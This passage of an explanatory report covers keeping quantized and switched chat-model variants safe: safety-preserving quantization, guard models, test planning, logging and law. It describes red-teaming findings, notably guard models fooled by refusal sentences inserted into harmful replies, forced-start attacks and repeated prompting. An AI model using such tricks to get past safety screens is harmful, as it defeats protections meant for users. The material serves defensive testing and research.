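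CAQ uses this loss to choose how to scale and rotate the numbers before rounding. These operations would leave the output of a full-precision model unchanged, but they change the rounding errors. Wee and colleagues tested CAQ with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). The table compares CAQ's accuracy on SafetyBench with that of OSTQuant, the method it builds on.

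| Model | Original | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

CAQ recovered about half of Llama 3.1's loss and a tenth of Qwen's. It raised Llama 3.1's perplexity only from 8.29 to 8.41 and increased the time to compress Llama 2 from 22 minutes to 26. It needs no safety examples, but it does need the pre-trained model, which a company may not have published.

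SafetyBench is weak evidence about refusals, since a Llama model tested by Kharinaev and colleagues kept its score on this multiple-choice test after losing its ability to refuse. Llama 3.1's score also varied with α (58.1% at 0.5, 60.1% at 0.75 and 59.0% at 1), so part of the gain may come from picking the best setting on the same test. The attack tests on Qwen2-7B are more relevant to refusal, and CAQ also did better than the other compression methods on those.

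In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair earlier damage from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model for a new task. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original model to distinguish its internal activity on harmful prompts from that on harmless ones. When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they keep its activity on harmless prompts close to what it was and push its activity on harmful prompts further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

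Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data containing between 0% and 20% harmful examples. Their 8-bit repair lowered the model's average harmful score from 37.3 to 7.6, while accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. They compared the repaired models with fine-tuned models at full precision, so the results don't separate the effect of the safety term from that of ordinary 8-bit rounding. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) proposes projecting quantized weights back towards directions associated with safety training.

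### Whether one repair can serve several variants

Q-resafe fits its correction to the rounding errors of one copy, so the correction may not suit another copy with different errors. In the opening section's example, rounding five weights raised a unit's sum from 1.02 to 1.17, and a correction of −0.15 repairs that copy. In Kaya's mirrored version, every error has the opposite sign and the sum is 0.87. The same correction would lower it to 0.72, doubling the error. Real corrections involve millions of weights and may partly carry over to other copies, but Kaya found that different errors shift compliance in different directions, so a developer has little reason to rely on this.

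Repairing each copy separately doesn't make them equally safe. For Llama with harmless examples, attack success after repair was 1.6% at 8 bits, 1.8% at 4, 5.9% at 3 and 12.4% at 2. If a copy could exceed the original model's 0.3% by at most 2 percentage points, only the 8-bit and 4-bit copies would pass. A direct test of whether repairs transfer between copies would apply the 4-bit copy's repair to the 3-bit copy and compare the result with the 3-bit copy's own repair.

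In some systems, developers can't repair one variant separately. NestedFP's two models share stored weights, so any change to the 8-bit model also changes the 16-bit one, and the developer would have to retest both. Tan and colleagues' method uses one set of classifiers for every model fine-tuned from the same original, but each fine-tuned model still needs its own quantization.

Training the full-precision model to tolerate disturbances might protect several variants at once. *Aligned but Fragile* proposes doing this in three stages. The developer gives the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, finds the layers where noise or quantization weakens safety most, and then refines those layers. For each refinement step, the training program adds a small random change v to the weights, measures the loss on safety examples, and repeats the measurement with v subtracted. The estimated slope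 is

[loss(weights + βv) − loss(weights − βv)] / 2β × v

where β sets the size of the change. The program moves the weights a little against this slope. If the loss is 0.5 with v added and 0.4 with v subtracted, the weights move in the direction of −v. Since the program measures the loss only at disturbed weights, it favours settings that stay safe when the weights shift slightly.

The table gives attack success for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench. The same trained weights underlie every row of a column.

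| Disturbance | Original | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong noise in the weights | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Noise in the activations | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |

One round of training therefore helped under two kinds of quantization and two kinds of noise, which is the best evidence here that a repair can cover several variants. Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. Refinement made no difference for 4-bit weights on this measure, and its largest gain was 2.3 points. Refinement's gain seems to come from the method rather than from longer training, because 100 ordinary steps followed by ten refinement steps gave lower average attack success than 110 ordinary steps.

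The copies also moved closer to the reference model. The gap in attack success shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0 for the copy with 4-bit weights, and from 15.0 to 5.3 for the copy with 4-bit weights and activations. A developer who allowed a gap of up to 2 points could barely accept the first copy and would have to reject the second. The procedure had used quantization to choose which layers to refine, so the results don't show how well the protection extends to a kind of compression it hadn't used. The procedure also slightly lowered average accuracy on 11 general tasks, from 67.8% to 66.6%.

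### One guard for several variants

Repairing a model's weights doesn't fix failures caused by a compressed cache or a short token budget. A guard model that screens replies can catch harmful ones whatever their cause. A guard model that screens only requests gives the same results for every variant, so a single test applies to all of them.

But equal verdicts don't give users equal protection. In the invented family from the opening section, A answers 3% of harmful requests and C answers 30%. If a guard misses 10% of these cases for both, users still get harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful requests from A and 3% from C. To protect C's users as well as A's, the guard could miss at most 1% of C's cases. The miss rates may also differ, because requests that get past A are probably well disguised and may also get past the guard, while C also answers plain requests that are easier to detect.

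Guards that run on small devices are often small themselves. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guards by inserting a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", into harmful replies while leaving the harmful content in place. They tried three such sentences and counted a failure if any of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

In each of three model families, the paper compares a guard of 0.6 or 1 billion parameters with one of 8 billion. Averaged over two test sets and three positions in the reply, the smaller guard's failure rate was higher by 6.3 percentage points for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. These are differences between two rates, although the paper prints them with a percent sign. For example, when the refusal was at the start of the reply in one test set, the failure rate was 21.7%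 for the small GuardReasoner and 16.0% for the large one.

A guard's training data may matter as well as its size. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, failed on 37.7% of harmful replies in the same test, but on 0.7% when Feng and colleagues inserted neutral sentences instead. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in its training data were labelled "unharmful", so the guard could have learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Two guards trained on a wider range of safe replies failed on about 5%. Feng and colleagues also lowered the average failure rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components associated with the error.

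Feng and colleagues compared guards of different sizes rather than quantized copies of one guard, and they inserted the refusals themselves. The error would matter for compressed chat models if they often began with a refusal and then helped anyway. Kadadekar's audit found reworded refusals, and garbled replies misled WildGuard in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who uses a guard to screen replies has to test it on text from each variant.

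### SafeShield

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, combine several checks around a small local model, Qwen3-4B. They divide the work into four decisions:

- Admission: whether to accept the request. The system first looks for known harmless patterns and accepts any match. Otherwise, it rejects requests that match a rule against harmful content or that a detector, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flags.
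- Routing: how to handle the request. A message that suggests a risk of self-harm, for instance, activates special instructions for the model.
- Evidence: whether the system has found documents reliable enough for the model to use in its answer.
- Release: whether to show the answer. The system checks it for harmful content, compares it with other answers to the same question and, if it used documents, checks that they support it.

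The system logs each decision and its reason, so a developer can see which check let a harmful answer through. Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 400 harmful HarmBench prompts with some of these checks switched off.

| Configuration | Attack success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 0.25% | 0.3 s |
| No admission check | 6.75% | 4.0 s |
| No release check | 0.25% | 0.3 s |
| Neither check | 16.5% | 2.4 s |
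| Model alone | 15.75% | 2.5 s |

One attack succeeded against the full system, compared with 63 against the model alone. The admission check accounted for most of this reduction. It also made the system faster, because a rejected request never reaches the model. Harmless requests don't get this speedup, and the release checks can require a lot of computation. In one test, the system generated five answers to judge whether a reply was consistent, which would use up much of the energy saved by running a small model.

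The system did less well on other prompts. On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, it blocked more of the harmful ones than the model alone (88.0% compared with 69.0%) but allowed fewer of the harmless ones (89.5% compared with 98.5%). It handled 83% of 600 varied scenarios correctly. It made the wrong decision in 45 of 240 cases involving harmful or adversarial requests, and in 36 of 120 that tested the safety of the output.

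Zhou and colleagues also tested how the decisions work together. When the system recorded a rejection at admission but let the request continue, the share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. When they instead withheld the retrieved documents from the release check, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A selector that saved memory by dropping those documents after the model had answered could cause the same problem, even if every check still ran.

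Zhou and colleagues designed the system so that developers can replace the chat model without reorganizing the checks. But they tested only one main model, so their results don't show whether the protection would stay the same with another variant. Some checks also use the chat model itself to test whether its answer agrees with the documents, so compressing the model could weaken both the answer and the check.

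## Testing every configuration a selector can reach

Repairing a copy or adding a guard model changes the system, so the developer has to test it again afterwards, in every configuration the selector can pick. The work has four steps:

1. List every setting that can vary while the system runs.
2. Remove the combinations that the selector cannot reach.
3. Test each remaining configuration against the safety requirement.
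4. Give the selector a list of the configurations that passed, and block all others.

A hypothetical assistant has three models (A, B and C), four weight formats (16, 8, 4 and 3 bits), three cache precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four token budgets (4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500). That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144 configurations.

It is easy to leave a setting off the list, such as the program used to run the model. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), a self-published study of small models on consumer hardware, found that switching from Ollama to vLLM lowered safety scores by 6 to 25 points, depending on the model. The report attributes the drop to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends, which differed between the two programs. The Ollama models were also compressed and the vLLM ones were not, so the template may not explain the whole drop.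 Whatever the cause, a developer who might use either program has 288 configurations to consider instead of 144.

Other limits reduce the number. If model A doesn't fit into the phone's memory at 16 bits, the selector can't reach 12 of the 144 configurations. If the selector sets the 500-token budget only when memory is short, and never keeps a 16-bit cache then, that also rules out 12. One configuration is in both groups, so 121 remain. The developer should still block the other 23 in the selector's code, because a newer phone with more memory could make some of them reachable.

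### Covering every pair of settings

Software engineers often have more combinations of settings than they can test. A covering array is a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings (or three, or more) occurs at least once. For the 144 configurations, 16 tests are enough to cover every pair, and this is the minimum because the four weight formats and four token budgets alone make 16 pairs. Each cell in this grid is one test and shows its model and cache precision.

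| Weights | 4,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | A, 16-bit cache | B, 4-bit cache | C, 16-bit cache | A, 8-bit cache |
| 8-bit | B, 8-bit cache | A, 8-bit cache | B, 4-bit cache | C, 16-bit cache |
| 4-bit | C, 4-bit cache | C, 16-bit cache | A, 8-bit cache | B, 4-bit cache |
| 3-bit | A, 16-bit cache | C, 8-bit cache | B, 16-bit cache | A, 4-bit cache |

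Pairwise testing saves more tests as the number of settings grows. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) give an example with ten on/off switches, which have 1,024 possible combinations. Six tests cover every pair of switch settings. They also note that finding the smallest test plan becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden.

The phone's two limits rule out three of the tests in the grid. Deleting those tests would leave some pairs of settings that users can reach untested, such as 8-bit weights with 500 tokens. Four changes fix the plan without adding a test. Model B replaces A in both 16-bit tests, the cache drops to 8 bits in the test with 8-bit weights and 500 tokens, and it rises to 16 bits in the test with 8-bit weights and 2,000 tokens.

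A plan that covers every pair of settings can still miss a failure that needs three settings at once. The grid tests C with 4-bit weights at 4,000 and 2,000 tokens, C with 8-bit weights at 500 tokens, and B with 4-bit weights at 500 tokens. It never tests C with 4-bit weights at 500 tokens, so if C stops refusing only in that combination, all 16 tests pass. A phone with a nearly empty battery is quite likely to use that combination. Covering every triple would take at least 48 tests, because three models, four weight formats and four budgets make 48 triples.

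How often a combination of settings causes a failure depends on the system. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency, most software failures are caused by one or two factors, and progressively fewer by three or more. NIST warns that testing all pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. For a system with four settings and 144 possible configurations, that means testing all 144.

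*Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) checked such plans against the results of testing all 26,256 configurations of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. Of these configurations, 35.7% failed, and six faults explained nearly all the failures. Five of the faults each required two particular features together, and the sixth required four.

| Plan | Tests | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
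| The JHipster team's own selection | 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 of 6 |
| Random selection of the same size | 41 | 4.5 of 6 on average |
| Every triple | 126 | 6 of 6 |
| Everything | 26,256 | 6 of 6 |

Testing every combination of three features exposed the fault involving four features partly by luck, since such a plan isn't guaranteed to cover every combination of four. Testing every configuration took 4,376 hours of processor time, and building the test system took another eight person-months.

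This method may suit refusal less well than software faults. A web application either builds or doesn't, but a refusal rate can fall by a few points, and one test may not distinguish that drop from chance. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. One failure in Kaya's results seems to involve three. The default 4-bit format made harmful replies more common in one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and only when the opening of the reply was forced, though the test without a forced opening also used different prompts.

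A covering array is therefore a good way to find problems early, but passing its tests doesn't show that the safeguards hold in the configurations it left out. If the developer stops after the 16 tests, the selector should be allowed to use only those 16 configurations, not all 121.

### How many prompts each configuration needs

To show that a configuration answers fewer than 1% of harmful requests, a developer can send it random harmful prompts and count the failures. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if a configuration refuses all 299 prompts, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

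That confidence applies to one configuration. If all 144 had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about seven of them (5%) would still pass. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% among the configurations. Each then has to pass a test with an error chance of 0.05/144, or about 0.035%:

n = ln(0.05/144) / ln(0.99) ≈ 793

| Configurations in the claim | Prompts for each | Total |
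|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 6 | 477 | 2,862 |
| 16 | 574 | 9,184 |
| 144 | 793 | 114,192 |

The correction remains valid even if every configuration gets the same prompts, so the developer can also use the results for paired comparisons with the reference model. However, the prompts must be independent of each other. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests make 300 prompts but provide much less information than 300 separate requests.

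These sample sizes allow no failures, which makes the test hard to pass. A configuration with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time with 299 prompts and 2% with 793. A developer who allows one failure needs 473 prompts for a single configuration instead of 299. A real test plan would allow several failures and use more prompts, so the totals in the table are minimums.

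The claim also covers only the kind of prompts in the sample. If the developer draws them from a public collection of ordinary requests in English, the result is little evidence about how the safeguards handle jailbreaks or requests in Korean. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most pre-release evaluations give limited evidence about rates in real use, and propose simulating that use instead.

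Attackers weaken the claim further because they don't choose prompts at random. With a failure rate of 1%, some prompts still work, and an attacker can search for them, share them and reuse them. Repeating one prompt can also help when the temperature is above 0. If a model answers a particular request 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. *The Instability of Safety* reports that 14.3% of 876 prompts fell below its threshold for consistent behaviour across random seeds and temperatures. Developers therefore need separate tests in which people or programs try to break each configuration, although these tests produce examples of failures rather than a reliable failure rate.

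### Full tests, screens and the supposed worst variant

Because full tests of every configuration are expensive, developers look for shortcuts. Each one replaces measurements with an assumption.

| Approach | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Test every reachable configuration in full | The list is complete and the prompts resemble real use |
| Screen all of them cheaply, then test the suspicious ones in full | The screen flags every dangerous configuration |
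| Test each setting separately and add up the effects | The settings don't affect one another |
| Test only the supposed worst configuration | The developer knows which one is worst |

*Predict Before You Deploy* (2026) sets out a screen for compressed copies of models that control robots. The screen compares the actions that the copy and the original would choose on recorded data. It accepts the copy if the difference is small enough, rejects it if the difference is large, and sends anything in between to a full test. This works without error if one threshold separates all acceptable copies from all degraded ones. The paper claims such a threshold only for a fixed model, set of tasks and way of measuring, because one 3-bit model degraded at a difference that another tolerated.

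Kaya's data on chat models include a counterexample to the assumption. MXFP4 worsened Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than the default 4-bit format did, but the default format made harmful replies more common and MXFP4 did not. So no threshold on prediction error could accept MXFP4 and reject the default format.

*Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) describes another failure of quick checks. Compressed models passed tests of perplexity, accuracy and similarity to the original, but when they had to carry out a written procedure as agents, they invented steps that were not in their instructions. The paper offers a better screen, based on the structure of the compression error, which correctly sorted all six groups of models it was tried on. Six groups are too few to justify skipping full tests. Kadadekar's screen for changes in refusal wording also has too little evidence behind it, because it has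 not been validated on new models.

A screen is still useful for deciding what to test first. If it flags half of the 121 configurations, the developer can start with those and often reject bad ones quickly. The other half have to stay off the selector's list until each passes a full test.

Banterhearts estimated the safety of 24 deployment configurations by adding the separately measured effects of quantization and of the number of simultaneous requests. The report acknowledges that nobody had tested whether the two interact. It also advises developers to increase the number of simultaneous requests without new safety tests, because it found that doing so had almost no effect on safety. But in its tests, Ollama processed the requests one after another, so the result doesn't apply to servers that process many at once. Prasad and Pal tested precision and temperature together, and an additive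 estimate needs to be checked against this kind of combined test.

Testing only the worst configuration requires the fewest tests, and developers will usually assume that the worst is the one with the fewest bits. Kaya's forced-start results for Qwen2.5-3B show that this assumption can be wrong.

| Format | Bits per weight | Change in harmful replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default with smaller groups | 5.00 | +4.1 |
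| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | +8.0 |
| Default | 4.50 | +6.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 |

A developer who tested only MXFP4 would have approved three copies with higher rates of harmful replies. Kaya found that the shift depends on the particular rounding errors, not on the number of bits. Banterhearts found that at about 2 bits, Llama 3.2 1B's safety score fell 35 points while the 3B version's rose 6. The gain is uncertain because the report's automatic scores agreed poorly with a judge model, but the two models clearly responded differently.

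### Switching in the middle of a conversation

Testing each configuration separately leaves out switches between them. After a switch, the new model continues a conversation that contains another model's answers.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how switching models during a conversation affects quality. They took nine models from several companies and had one model write every answer in a conversation except the last, which another model wrote. They compared the score of that last answer with the score the same model got when it had written every answer itself. They ran 200 conversations on each of two tests for each of the 72 ordered pairs of models.

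On Multi-IF, which adds new formatting and content rules at every turn, 18 of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect. On CoQA, a set of questions about a text, 16 did. Chance alone would produce about four in each. The largest effects on Multi-IF were improvements, but some switches made the last answer worse. The table gives two examples of each:

| Earlier answers | Last answer | Change in success rate (points) |
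|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-nano | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano | +10.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.6 |

A weak model often did better when it followed a strong one, probably because it copied the format of the strong model's answers. Staying within one company's models helped on CoQA but not on Multi-IF, as the table shows. On CoQA, switching among the three GPT-5 models changed almost nothing.

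Khraishi and colleagues did not measure refusals, but the same copying could strengthen or weaken safety. If A has refused a request twice, C may keep refusing when it takes over on low battery. But if C has already given part of a harmful answer and the user then plugs in the phone, A takes over a conversation in which the assistant was already helping. That resembles Kaya's forced start, which weakens refusal even in uncompressed models. A test would replay the same conversation with each order of models and end it with the same harmful request.

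Testing every switch is impractical for a large family, because 144 configurations have 20,592 ordered pairs. Khraishi and colleagues found that two numbers per model, one for its influence on later models and one for its sensitivity to earlier ones, explained 70% to 74% of the variation in their results. If refusals followed a similar pattern, a developer could test a sample of switches and look more closely at the worst ones. This approach could still miss a dangerous pair, because the two numbers leave some of the variation unexplained.

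When the system switches variants, it can pass on a conversation as text or as a stored KV cache. With text, the new variant processes the whole conversation and builds its own cache, which takes time and energy. Reusing the old cache avoids this, but generally works only between variants of one model, because another model's keys and values have a different meaning and often a different size. Even between a 16-bit and a 4-bit copy of one model, the cached numbers differ slightly from those the new variant would have computed. Four weight formats of one model make 12 ordered pairs of different variants. For each pair, the developer can compare the new variant's refusals when it uses the old variant's cache with its refusals when it uses its own. If they differ, rebuilding the cache at every switch removes the problem.

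Rapid switching between variants increases the number of cases to test. A selector that changes from A to B below a 20% charge and back above it may alternate between them as the reading fluctuates. Over ten turns, the two variants can run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. Rapid switching also lets a user put the same request to both variants within a few minutes. Engineers usually prevent this alternation with two thresholds, for example by switching down at 20% and back up only at 30%. A stricter rule would allow at most one switch per conversation, from A to B, which leaves 11 possible sequences over ten turns, few enough that a developer could test them all.

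### Logging variants and withdrawing them

Once the assistant is in use, the developer has to know which configuration wrote each answer. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording the model for every turn, watching the first answers after a switch closely and replaying old conversations before changing a model or fallback. The name of a model file is not enough for such a record. Ferrara points out that two identical files can compute at different precision, because the program that runs them also decides how to do the arithmetic. A useful record would include:

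- a checksum of the weight file and the version of the program that ran it
- the precision actually used for the weights, the calculations and the cache
- the chat template, system prompt, temperature, token budget and reasoning mode
- the version of the guard model, and whether it ran
- the reason for any switch, and whether the new variant reused the old cache

None of this requires storing what the user wrote. A program can check the configuration in each record against the list of tested configurations and raise an alarm if it isn't there.

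The log can't show a fault that changes answers without changing any recorded setting, so the developer also needs to test the live system regularly. Suppose a variant normally answers 3% of harmful prompts, and the developer sends it 200 new ones each day. An alarm set to go off at 13 or more answers would go off by mistake about once in four months. If the variant's rate rose to 10%, the alarm would have about a 97% chance of going off the same day. The developer has to send these prompts to each variant separately, because the ordinary selector would send only about two of the 200 to a variant that handles 1% of traffic, and that variant's failure would barely change the overall rate.

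People outside the company usually can't make such checks. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. It looked for a version number for the evaluated model, an identifier that shows users which version is answering, and a statement of which changes lead to new tests. No provider met the full standard. The paper also probed one deployment for 30 days and found that behaviour can change over time, but without those identifiers it couldn't determine what caused the changes.

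When a variant fails, the developer has to check what the selector will pick instead before removing the variant from the selector's list and discarding any caches it wrote. Withdrawing variant C leaves the assistant without a model to run when the battery is nearly empty, unless a tested fallback exists. Offline phones won't receive the new list, so a developer might give each list an expiry date.

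### Legal duties and Ferrara's proposal

Existing laws require tests but attach them to a "model" or a "system". The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to document the results. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A developer who lists all variants in the original assessment would probably not need a new one when the selector switches between them, but might need one after adding a 3-bit copy later.

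California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. It is unclear whether a 4-bit copy or a compressed cache counts as substantially modified. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and focuses on catastrophic risks, so a phone model with a billion parameters would normally fall outside it.

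In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) proposes closing this gap by having every evaluation state the precision and configuration of the tested model. He also wants developers to retest compressed copies for bias in open-ended answers, in more than one language. He argues against requiring any particular remedy, because having a model reason before it answers roughly halved the bias in some model families and did nothing in others.

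In Ferrara's own study, labels like "4-bit" overstate a model's compression by 11% to 40%. The essay mistakenly says they understate it by a factor of 3 to 14, but that factor is how much smaller the compressed models are than the originals. A rule should therefore ask for the measured number of bits and a checksum of the file, since the label provides neither.

Ferrara calls the disclosure requirement "small, cheap, and specific", which is fair because the developer already knows the configuration. But a company could reasonably object to the cost of the new tests. Generating the minimum of 114,192 replies for 144 configurations would take about 159 hours at five seconds each, which is affordable. Having people check every reply, at one minute each, would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Adding languages and open-ended questions would multiply that work, and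 a small company that compresses someone else's model might not be able to pay for it.

The amount of testing depends mostly on how many configurations the company lets the selector use. With six instead of 144, the minimum is 2,862 replies, which one person could check in about 48 hours. Dynamic-OFA works with a list of only 13 networks, and a phone assistant could probably also work with a handful of well-chosen configurations, though it would sometimes use a little more energy than with the best of the 144.
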